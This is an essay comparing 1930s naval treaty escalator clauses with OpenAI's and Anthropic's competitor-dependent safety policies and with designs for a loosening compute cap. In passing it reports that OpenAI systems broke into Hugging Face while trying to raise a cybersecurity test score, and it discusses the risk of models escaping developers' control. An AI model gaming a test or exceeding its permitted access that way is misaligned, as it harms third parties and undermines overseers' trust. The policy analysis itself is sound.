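From June 1938 to September 1939, Britain, France and the United States all designed or built battleships within the 45,000-ton limit, apart from the small excess in the Iowa contract. Only the American navy clearly wanted to go higher. Its sketches of January 1938 and the later Montana class suggest that it would have built ships of 50,000 to 60,000 tons without a ceiling. This comparison is imperfect because the Montanas date from wartime, when the navy had more money and more reason to build big.

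The ceiling did not restrain Germany. The Bismarck class had exceeded the 35,000-ton limit before the parties raised it, and the H class exceeded the 45,000-ton limit a year after Germany agreed to it. So the raised limit restrained the three governments that trusted one another to report their ships, chiefly the United States, but not Germany, which was willing to deceive them.

### How little time the limit had

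Battleships took so long to build that the new limit could barely have affected any fleet before the treaty expired at the end of 1942. Yamato took 49 months from keel to completion and Musashi 52. A ship begun the day after the protocol and built at Yamato's pace would have entered service in August 1942, but nobody was ready to start that soon. Britain needed about a year from asking for the money to laying the first keel, and the United States took two years. The first Iowas joined the fleet in 1943, by which time the treaty would have expired even without a war.

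Japan gained time by keeping Yamato's size secret. By the same arithmetic, the United States would have had to learn the ship's true size and give a second notice by about the beginning of September 1938 to have an equally large ship in service by the end of 1942. This assumes that it built as fast as Japan and had a design ready. If it had learned the truth only when Yamato entered service in December 1941, the clause would still have allowed it to build a matching ship, but it could not have finished one by the end of 1942.

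Nobody can know whether the parties would have raised the limit again if peace had lasted. Japan launched Yamato in August 1940, and a hull 127 feet wide would have been hard to hide once the ship left the yard. Article 25 would then have allowed another round of notices and another ninety days, and the American navy would presumably have asked for something like the Montana. Britain, which had struggled to pay for 40,000 tons, would have had to decide whether a common ceiling of 60,000 tons was still worth having.

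## AI commitments that already depend on what rivals do

Some AI companies already have rules that work in part like the naval clauses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a policy on what they must do before they train or release a dangerous model. Both policies make some of these duties depend on what competitors do. The policies are voluntary, and each company can change its own without a rival's consent.

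The naval treaties capped the size of ships, while these policies mostly concern safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons and security that prevents thieves from copying a model. Loosening such a policy means accepting weaker safeguards or giving up a promise to wait.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each capability has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level could, for example, help someone with basic training create a known biological threat, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could do something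 fundamentally new, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards for such a model even during development, and it committed to halting further development until it had specified them.

A section on "marginal risk" deals with outsiders. It applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. Such a system could raise the danger to the world so much that OpenAI's own precautions would do less to reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

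- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

One outsider's product is enough to trigger this clause, as one oversized ship was under Article 25 of the 1936 treaty. The change also applies only to one capability area, much as an increase under the 1930 clause applied only to the category named in the notice. But OpenAI does not have to consult anyone outside the company or wait ninety days. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

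OpenAI's announcement of the framework mentioned only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a system that a rival has developed and kept private. Outsiders can test a released model, at least through its public interface, but they may know no more about a private one than the naval attachés knew about Yamato. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation, which a competitor's silence would hardly provide. The treaty powers used a looser standard in 1938, when they treated Japan's refusal to answer as support for the reports.

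### How far OpenAI could go

The third condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, but that minimum depends on the rival. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI stood at 80 when a competitor released a comparable model at 30. OpenAI could then drop to 31. If the competitor later dropped to 10, OpenAI could drop to 11. Two companies that both had this clause could not push each other's safeguards down, because each would have to stay above the other. The danger comes from a developer with no such rule, which could drop to near 0 and allow every company with the clause to drop almost as far.

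The condition on overall risk ought to prevent this, but it is weaker when several companies apply it separately. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 to 5 per cent, and each of five other developers would add 0.2 percentage points by loosening its safeguards. Each could reasonably call its addition small, but together they would add a full percentage point. The naval parties at least had to consult each other about their combined response.

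OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also takes rivals into account when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the public evidence about their safeguards. Because this is part of the ordinary assessment, OpenAI does not have to confirm a rival's conduct rigorously or announce an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may redact or summarise it. Outsiders might therefore find it hard to tell whether OpenAI judged a safeguard sufficient on its merits or because competitors were doing less.

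When OpenAI's new framework appeared, critics objected to the clause on adjusting requirements, among other parts (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a more detailed commentary on the thresholds and safeguards, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

That gap became urgent in 2026. In May, a separate OpenAI (2026) document on the company's legal obligations described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the framework because its new model, Astra, was close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If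 that means 20 per cent more computing for the same work, a rival without such monitoring could do a fifth more work with the same hardware, which is the kind of disadvantage that tempts a company to loosen its rules.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards for Astra. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, the company designated Astra its first model to reach the Critical level and said that it required stronger safeguards. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, under which a rival's Critical model could also trigger the marginal-risk clause. It is less clear whether OpenAI could then also relax its promise to halt development, since the clause refers only to the "level of safeguards".

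### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained an earlier, simpler rule in version 2.2, which committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The original 2023 policy acknowledged that this implied a temporary pause in training if safety work fell behind. PC Gamer quoted that passage when it reported that the commitment had been dropped. The older policy was less firm than it looked, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

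Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. This version separated what the company would do whatever its competitors did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a new appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, sets out these commitments in detail.

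The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one stopped while others continued, the danger might increase. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

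GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the change, describes a second justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk.

The first argument is stronger against stopping entirely than against keeping costly safeguards. A company may lose its place among the leading developers if it pauses for a year, but spending more on security may only reduce its profit. The argument also assumes that the field is safer with Anthropic among the leaders, which the company is poorly placed to judge impartially. The problem raised in the second argument is real, but the new policy creates a similar one. Anthropic's duties to delay now depend on clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence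 that its close competitors are all being careful, so it has an incentive to doubt both.

### What Anthropic still promises to do

Where Anthropic's commitments about competitors require a delay, they apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The company would also treat the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled and the automation of research plausibly accounted for much of the change.

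Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase. Progress at double speed would therefore mean an 81-fold increase in a single year. Since July the policy has also made clear that the overall rate is what counts. If AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it equally, this second test would not apply.

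Once a model qualifies, Anthropic's duty to delay depends on its position:

| Anthropic's position | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Competitors have such models or soon will, and it has strong evidence that all of them can make that argument | Delay as needed until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
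| Competitors have such models or soon will, and it lacks strong evidence about even one of them | No duty to delay under the competitor commitments |
| It cannot tell whether competitors are close | No duty to delay, unless the evidence about their safety meets the second test |

The first duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its nearest competitor were twelve months behind, and Anthropic regarded three months as the smallest significant lead, it could stop for at most nine months before the duty ended. The policy gives no figure for a significant lead, so Anthropic would have to choose one.

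The second duty resembles the 14-inch gun limit of 1936, which would have applied only if every Washington power accepted it. One careless competitor would prevent the duty from applying. One secretive competitor would also prevent it, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them.

Anthropic's policy handles uncertainty in the opposite way from the naval safeguards. Under Article 25, the 35,000-ton limit applied by default, and weak evidence about Japan made the Americans hesitate to depart from it. Neither duty in Anthropic's policy applies when the evidence about competitors is weak. The company expects that in many cases it will lack enough information and have to use its best judgement.

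Under a third, less demanding commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any significantly better safety measure that a competitor adopts, if it could do so at similar or lower cost. It does not have to delay anything.

The appendix allows Anthropic to be more cautious, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. The pause is evidence that a company may hold back a product while competitors continue. It is weaker evidence about the situation that worried Anthropic in February, because a company can pause general release without pausing training.

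### Judgement and disclosure at Anthropic

Anthropic is more specific about who must approve a decision to go ahead because of its rivals. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the company's risk assessment. If the assessment relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to a danger others have already created, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust is a separate body whose powers under the policy include approving outside reviewers. OpenAI's section on marginal risk contains no comparable requirement.

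Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on the marginal argument, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors in the report. It must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if it thinks they add little to the total.

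These reports may appear after the decision. Anthropic can start using a model internally between reports and explain its reasons in the next one, though it must publish an analysis within thirty days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The naval parties, by contrast, had to explain a departure before making it. Outside reviewers can see an almost complete report, and the policy requires outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. However, the reviewers only advise and cannot stop a release.

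The main differences between the two companies' provisions are these:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Normal position | The safeguards apply unless a rival triggers the clause | The duty to delay applies only if certain facts about rivals hold |
| Evidence about rivals | Rigorous confirmation before loosening | Clear or strong evidence before the duty applies |
| Who decides | Leadership, on an internal group's advice | Chief executive and policy officer, with the board and trust if the marginal argument is important |
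| What the public learns | That OpenAI has adjusted its safeguards, with support for the claim that they are still stronger | A comparison with rivals and the reasons for continuing |
| What remains | Safeguards stronger than the rival's | The company's own safety plans and the freedom to pause |

OpenAI's provision is closer to an escalator clause, because it starts from a requirement and loosens it. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, but it describes its broader safety goals as public targets instead of hard commitments.

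Anthropic recommends that AI companies protect any model that can automate AI research against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their models. Another capable holdout would therefore mean tighter security for everyone else, whereas under an escalator clause it would mean a higher limit.

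### Calls to pace the frontier

A company's own policy cannot stop its competitors from carrying on. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that sought government help with this problem. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

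The letter did not propose a limit. thezvi strongly endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but stressed that it asked for ways to coordinate in the future, not for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the political climate in Washington might explain this. The letter therefore left open what should happen if a capable state refused to take part, a question for any later agreement.

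Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that all the companies might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each fears being the only one to do so. The problem had become more pressing that month, when OpenAI's systems broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, argued that survival required a coordinated slowdown.

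Temporary pauses by individual companies do not resolve the dilemma. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that such pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. In October, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its existing rules mostly cover safeguards for particular models, while this framework would also address the speed of research.

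*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that a developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its research. Other developers would learn of the discovery and pause related work too, and each would resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

If a rival develops a dangerous model, everyone stops under this scheme, whereas OpenAI's clause says OpenAI may relax its safeguards if the rival has failed to take comparable precautions. The difference depends largely on whether the rival is cooperating. A developer that reports its discovery and stops gives the others a reason to stop too, but one that continues could gain on everyone who has paused.

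### What happens if a state stays out

Amodei (2026) tried to answer this question for states in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalled his earlier proposal that democratic governments and industry should govern the pace of AI together. Under that proposal, the United States would also seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He now suggested legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building their successors. He still rejected a complete pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

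Amodei's answer to a holdout is therefore mainly pressure, combined with a slowdown that the leading countries can tolerate. Anthropic also argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not make it easier for China to catch up. By contrast, the parties to the naval treaties responded to Japan's ships by allowing themselves larger ones, and the treaties had no provision for restricting Japan's supply of steel or guns.

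However, the size of their lead limits how long the participating countries can slow down. Suppose they are twelve months ahead and cut their pace by half while the holdout continues at full speed. They lose six months of their lead every year, so it lasts two years. If export controls slow the holdout to three-quarters speed, they lose only three months a year and the lead lasts four years. These figures assume that everyone can measure the lead, which is difficult if the holdout keeps its best models secret.

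The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead over China is larger than Amodei thinks it is, and regards the China objection to a pause as manageable. He also asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included "all relevant parties". If Amodei says yes, his objection is to the terms of a pause. If he says no, a better agreement with China would not change his mind, because he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this, but the blogger sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to find out in time.

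A pause that applied only if all relevant parties joined would protect each of them from stopping alone. It would also give each a veto, like the one the 14-inch gun limit gave Japan.

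## What the naval clauses imply for a compute cap that loosens

### The three uses compared

Anyone drafting a cap on AI training runs would have to decide, as the naval negotiators did, what the parties may do when a state outside the agreement exceeds its limits. The two London treaties contained three different answers, all of which took effect within just under two years.

| | 1936: destroyers and submarines | 1937: battleship guns | 1938: battleship tonnage |
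|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New warships built outside Part III, as judged by the party concerned | A Washington power's failure to accept 14 inches by 1 April | An oversized ship that an outside power had authorised, built or acquired |
| Evidence | Submarines under construction in Europe in July; general insecurity in December | Japan's formal refusal | Unconfirmed reports, and Japan's refusal to answer them |
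| Size of response | 40,000 tons of old British destroyers, then increases by the others | From 14 inches to 16 | From 35,000 tons to 45,000 |
| Delay | None | None after the deadline | Ninety days |
| Outcome | No new ships, and the totals soon expired | New American battleships with 16-inch guns, British ones with 14-inch | A ceiling that lasted until the war |

The size of the response did not depend on how much the outsider was building in any of these cases. Britain had chosen its 40,000 tons to suit its post-treaty fleet. That tonnage amounted to 37 destroyers, all more than twelve years old, according to an Admiralty answer in Hansard (1936). The 16-inch gun limit was the old Washington maximum, and the 45,000 tons of 1938 reflected what the United States wanted for its own navy.

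The delays under Articles 21 and 25 differed less than the treaty texts suggest. Article 21 had no waiting period, but the correspondence listed in the State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* begins on 30 April 1936, eleven weeks before Britain gave notice. Britain therefore spent almost as long in informal talks as Article 25 would have required it to wait.

### A cap of 10^27 FLOP

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it uses. Suppose that three states, A, B and C, agree to allow no training run above 10^27 FLOP. They then hear that a holdout has trained a model with 3 × 10^27. A wants to match it. B is content with the present cap. C has long wanted a larger model and already has plans for one that would use 5 × 10^27.

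Under a clause modelled on Article 21, A decides that the foreign run has affected its security, tells the others that it needs 3 × 10^27, and may start training the same day. A has tripled its limit, so B and C may triple theirs. C can then cite the same run in its own notice and claim 5 × 10^27, which entitles A and B to that figure too. The clause lets a party claim what it thinks it needs, so the size of the holdout's model does not limit the increase.

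Nobody would check these claims. In May 1936 Churchill asked what tribunal would decide whether Britain had to scrap five serviceable cruisers. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, answered that there was none, and that using Article 21 depended on the governments' "judgment and good faith" (Hansard 1936). The same day Stanley Baldwin, the Prime Minister, said Britain had a clear case for more destroyers but he had been careful not to claim a right to more cruisers. Seven months later his government used Article 21 to keep the five cruisers. A and C could keep their new limits even if the report about the holdout's model proved false, because Article 21 had no provision for withdrawing an increase.

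Under an Article 4(2) design, the parties write both numbers into the agreement. The cap is 10^27 if the holdout accepts it by a set date and, say, 3 × 10^27 if it does not. The report has no legal effect. The cap rises if the holdout refuses to sign, even if the holdout has never trained a large model. If it signs, the cap stays at 10^27 even if the report is true, and the parties need another clause to respond. C may not train at 5 × 10^27 in either case.

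An Article 25 design would require A to state precisely what it wanted and why, then consult the others for ninety days. After that, each could train whatever it considered necessary unless they had agreed on a new common cap. If C said it would accept only a cap of 5 × 10^27 or no cap, B would have to choose between those two options, as Britain did in 1938. If B chose the cap, the holdout's reported model would fall well within it, as the rumoured Japanese ships fell within the new naval limit.

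Of the three designs, only this one would make the parties wait, and better evidence might arrive in that time. But the holdout would have to want to clear itself. When Japan did not want to, Britain treated the reports as "substantially correct", in the words of its note as printed by Papers Past. In the example, the cap would stay at 5 × 10^27 for the rest of the agreement unless all three parties agreed to lower it, even if they later learned that the report was false.

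| Design | When a party may exceed 10^27 | Largest lawful run in the example | If the report is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 21 | At once | 5 × 10^27, or whatever a party says it needs | The increases stand |
| Article 4(2) | After the deadline, if the holdout has not accepted the cap | 3 × 10^27 | It makes no difference, since only the holdout's acceptance counts |
| Article 25 | After ninety days | 5 × 10^27, or no limit if the talks fail | The holdout has ninety days to disprove it, and then the new cap stands |

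The fixed fallback is the safest of the three against rumour, but it does badly if the holdout has gone further than the drafters expected. If the holdout had really trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the parties would be limited to less than a third of that.

### Whether ninety days is too long

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is a factor of 1.49 every ninety days. Anthropic's policy gives a threefold annual increase as its example of normal growth, or a factor of 1.31 over the same period. A holdout that trained at 3 × 10^27 when A gave notice could therefore be training at 3.9 to 4.5 × 10^27 by the end of the talks.

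Japan took 49 months to build Yamato, a period in which fivefold annual growth would multiply training computation about 700 times. A ninety-day delay was only about 6 per cent of that build time, and the same share of a hundred-day training run would be six days. Governments are unlikely to agree on a new cap in six days. In 1938 Washington needed three weeks just to answer the British request for a figure, even though the three governments involved were on good terms.

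The delay would set a party back less than these figures suggest if it ordered chips and designed the model during the talks, much as a navy could prepare to start building a battleship on the ninety-first day. The more serious difference is when the delay begins. A foreign government only had to authorise an oversized ship to trigger Article 25, and the ship would then take years to enter service. A model is usable soon after its training run ends, and the parties may not hear about the run until then.

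A compute clause could let the parties begin responding earlier if its trigger were a data centre large enough for a training run above the cap. Data centres take longer to build than models take to train, and they are harder to hide. But the same chips could train many smaller models or serve ordinary customers, so a large data centre would show only that the holdout could exceed the cap. If the parties could act on that alone, they might loosen their limit in response to a country that was keeping within it.

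Rapid growth also makes a fixed fallback go out of date. At fivefold growth a year, a fallback of three times the cap covers only about eight months of growth, so a clause modelled on Article 4(2) could need a new number within a year. Article 4(2)'s own fallback, the 16-inch gun limit, had been in use since 1922.

More efficient algorithms reduce the pressure to exceed the cap. In Anthropic's example, efficiency triples in a normal year, so A could get about as much from 10^27 FLOP next year as the holdout got from 3 × 10^27 this year. The holdout would have advanced further by then, but A would be a year behind the model that had alarmed it and might accept that delay.

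### What escape-clause theory adds

Most of the theory of escape clauses concerns trade agreements, which often let a government raise tariffs for a time when imports are hurting a domestic industry. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled two governments that set trade barriers repeatedly, without knowing how much domestic pressure either will face. In their model, a government under extreme pressure breaks the agreement if there is no escape clause, and cooperation may collapse. An escape clause lets the government raise its barriers temporarily, accept a penalty agreed in advance, and then return to the rules.

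Using the clause has to be burdensome enough to deter routine use, but not so burdensome that a party won't use it in an emergency. Suppose exceeding a limit is worth 2 units to a party in an ordinary year and 10 in an emergency. If using the clause imposes a burden of 1 unit, the party will use it every year and the limit will mean little. If the burden is 12, the party will never use the clause and may leave the agreement in an emergency. If the burden is 5, it will use the clause only in emergencies. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that a clause with a suitable burden makes an agreement easier to reach and more durable, partly because accepting the burden shows that a government intends to go on cooperating.

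The naval clauses required almost nothing of this kind from a party that used them. It owed the others no compensation, and under the 1936 treaty it only had to keep old ships in service. Bigger battleships were expensive, and a commentary carried by the Waikato Times in April 1938 argued that only the fear of falling behind could make governments "incur the enormous costs" of abandoning the limits. But that expense falls hardest on the poorer parties, and it doesn't compensate the others for the alarm a new ship causes them.

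The trade model also assumes that the pressure comes from inside one country and eventually passes. A holdout's battleship or AI model affects all the parties and may stay in service for years, so there is less reason to expect anyone to return to the old limit.

In *Seeking Escape* (2009), Krzysztof Pelc questioned the emphasis on cost. He argued that governments have increasingly been able to use trade escape clauses without paying compensation, and that the main restraint is having to show that their circumstances are exceptional. Article 21 was weak by this standard too, because each party judged its own needs.

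A compute agreement could discourage parties from exceeding the cap without good reason by requiring any party that did so to open its larger run to inspectors from the others. An honest party would lose some secrecy, but considerably less than a party using the holdout as an excuse to race.

### Why parties might want such a clause

The main attraction of a cap that can loosen is that it protects signatories if a rival outside the agreement exceeds the limit. A state asked to accept a cap of 10^27 may refuse to sign if it would have no lawful way to respond to a rival that goes to 10^28. The United States reasoned this way in 1936, when Roosevelt made an escape clause a condition of limiting ship size. Davis later told the Senate committee, in testimony reproduced by the online archive ibiblio, that the country had "nothing to lose in trying it out". He had a point, since the likely alternative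 was no treaty.

An escalator clause may also keep existing parties in a treaty. Britain, France and the United States stayed in theirs in 1938 and kept exchanging information, though the United States could have abandoned the limits altogether. But a clause cannot keep in a state that dislikes the treaty's basic terms. Days after Japan invoked Article 21 in December 1936, its navy minister, Admiral Nagano, welcomed the end of the treaties as freedom from an unjust restriction, according to Papers Past's *Naval Freedom*.

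It is harder to show that an escalator clause deters a holdout. Britain tried to use one this way in January 1937, when it instructed its ambassador in Tokyo to ask Japan to do nothing that would lead other powers to invoke the clause "and so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", as Hull reported. Japan still refused the gun limit and was already planning the battleship Yamato.

Japan had good reason to want foreign battleships to stay small, so the threat of larger ones mattered to it. But the threat applied only if the other powers found out about Japan's own oversized ships, which it could hope to hide. Suppose a holdout gains 5 units from training an oversized model and would lose 8 from the parties' response if they discovered it. On average, it gains by training the model as long as the chance of discovery is below 62.5 per cent. Better monitoring would then deter it more reliably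 than a more generous escalator clause.

### How loosening can go wrong

Secrecy is the first difficulty, as it was with Japan in 1938. If a state keeps its AI programme secret for military reasons, other states could not easily tell whether its largest run was above the cap or well below it.

The party that wants the highest limit can also end up setting the new cap for everyone. Britain could accept the American figure because it did not expect to fight the American navy. The Evening Post's *Capital Ships* (1938) attributed the concession to relations "no longer involving naval rivalry and jealousy". If the parties to a compute cap included both the United States and China, each might see the other's larger models as a greater danger than the holdout's. A new common cap set by the more ambitious of the two would then make the other less secure, and that country might have done better to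 leave the original breach unanswered.

Loosening can also spread to countries outside the talks. In April 1938, while the three governments were still consulting, Hermann Göring's newspaper hinted that Germany could build 42,000-ton battleships as soon as Britain did, according to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand. The newspaper claimed that Germany's naval treaty with Britain did not regulate the size of ships, ignoring the 1937 agreement. A state looking for a reason to train larger models could likewise point to the parties' own training runs, even if a false report had prompted those runs.

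A limit that has risen is unlikely to come down, since the party that wanted the increase would have to agree. A single false alarm could therefore raise the cap permanently, and the risk of one builds up over time. If each year brings a 10 per cent chance of a false report convincing enough to trigger the clause, the chance of at least one such report over five years is 41 per cent.

### When matching the holdout adds to the danger

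A battleship mainly threatens its owner's enemies. When Britain built one in reply to a foreign ship, it gained some protection, and nobody had to worry that the Royal Navy would lose control of it. Some AI risks are of the same kind. If the holdout might use its model to attack the parties' computer networks, a comparable model could help the parties defend themselves.

The comparison fails if the danger is that a sufficiently powerful system will escape its developers' control. Suppose, for illustration, that every model trained with 3 × 10^27 FLOP carries an independent 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms everyone. The holdout's model alone creates a risk of 2 per cent. If A, B and C respond by training one each, the risk nearly quadruples, to 7.8 per cent.

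If the report was false, the holdout's model does not exist and poses no risk, but the parties' three models create a risk of 5.9 per cent. A mistaken departure from the naval limits wasted money and worried other navies, whereas here the parties would create the danger that the cap was meant to prevent.

Two fair replies are that the parties may be more careful than the holdout, so each of their models carries less risk, and that a well-controlled model may help contain a badly controlled one. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this kind of reasoning in their rules about competitors. In the example, the three extra models would have to cut the holdout's risk by more than they added. If each carried a risk of 0.1 per cent and together they halved the holdout's, the total could fall from 2 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. A net reduction is much less plausible if all four developers use similar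 methods that none of them fully understands.

The three states could instead train one model jointly. This would give all of them access to a model as large as the holdout's and, on the original assumptions, would raise the total risk only to 4 per cent. The naval powers could not share a ship in this way, because it can be in only one place and under one command, whereas copies of a model can serve several governments at once. Rival states might still find it very hard to agree on who could use the model and for what.

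### Possible repairs

Requiring convincing evidence before a cap loosens would help guard against false reports, but in 1938 such a rule would have rewarded Japan for its secrecy. Washington still lacked convincing evidence of an oversized Japanese ship four months after work on Yamato had begun, so the rule would have kept the other navies at 35,000 tons.

The parties could attach different consequences to different levels of evidence. A credible report might open talks and allow them to order chips, while only a finding by an agreed technical panel would let them train above the cap. They could then use the ninety days to investigate as well as to bargain. The holdout would also need a private way to clear itself. Johnson reports that in March 1938 the Foreign Office warned that if its conversation with the Japanese ambassador became public, "any chance of success would be lost". Britain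 could not have checked Japan's answer. To check the holdout's answer, the panel would need access to the holdout's computers or their records.

A maximum ceiling, like those in Articles 4(2) and 6(2) of the 1936 treaty, would limit how far the most ambitious party could exceed the cap. If a compute clause allowed no more than a doubling, C could not use the report of 3 × 10^27 to train at 5 × 10^27. But A could not match the holdout either, because it would have to stop at 2 × 10^27. At fivefold annual growth, a doubling covers only about five months, so the parties would soon be unable to match a determined holdout. Each party would have to decide whether the clause gave it enough protection to make signing worthwhile.

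Automatic expiry, which Article 25 lacked, would make the parties justify a departure again after, say, a year. It could stop further oversized runs, but the larger models already trained would still exist when the old cap returned. Under the 1930 treaty's disposal rules, as reproduced at NavWeaps, a navy that replaced a ship usually had six months to strip the old one of its guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment, and another twelve to sink it or break it up. Other navies could see a half-dismantled ship in a harbour, but it is much harder to prove that a government has deleted every copy of a model. Even if it had, its researchers would remember what they had learned from the run.

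A rule that restored the old cap if the holdout joined would give it a reason to join. The naval protocol of 1938 had no such rule, and when Italy acceded that December, the limit stayed at 45,000 tons. Under such a rule, however, a holdout could finish its model, sign at once, and force the others back to 10^27 before they had matched it. To prevent this, the agreement could restore the cap only after the holdout had opened the model to inspection and accepted restrictions on its use. That would make joining less attractive, but without such a condition A and C would have a strong reason to rush their own models to completion before the cap returned.

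With all four repairs, the false report in the example would lead to an investigation and some early orders for chips, but no oversized run. If the report were true and the panel confirmed it, the parties could train at up to 2 × 10^27 for a year, still less compute than the holdout's model used. The cap would then return to 10^27 unless the panel renewed its finding. B would probably welcome these terms. C might well refuse them, and A's answer would depend on how much it feared the holdout. The American government of 1936 was somewhere between A and C, and it would probably not have signed such a strict treaty.

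### Article 29

The 1936 treaty discouraged this kind of borrowing. Article 29 stated that none of its provisions would "constitute a precedent for any future treaty", according to the parliamentary print held by the National Library of New Zealand. The 1930 treaty had a narrower reservation, that its terms would not prejudice any party's position at the next conference. The purpose was probably diplomatic, so that a government that had accepted a 35,000-ton limit on battleships in 1936 could ask for something different in 1942 without the others citing its earlier signature against it. Britain still copied the safeguards into its agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union within sixteen months.

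Article 29 has no bearing on whether the clauses were well designed, but there is little evidence to judge them by. Japan was the holdout in two of the three cases, and the war ended the 1938 limit before any country had finished a battleship under it. None of the clauses was ever applied to a weapon that might endanger its own builder.

In an additional protocol signed the same day (text also at NavWeaps), the delegates hoped that governments would keep giving advance notice of new ships and exchanging information about them after the treaty expired in 1942. The parties to a compute cap could do the same with planned training runs, whether or not they ever let the cap rise, though they would still learn nothing this way about a state that refused to join.
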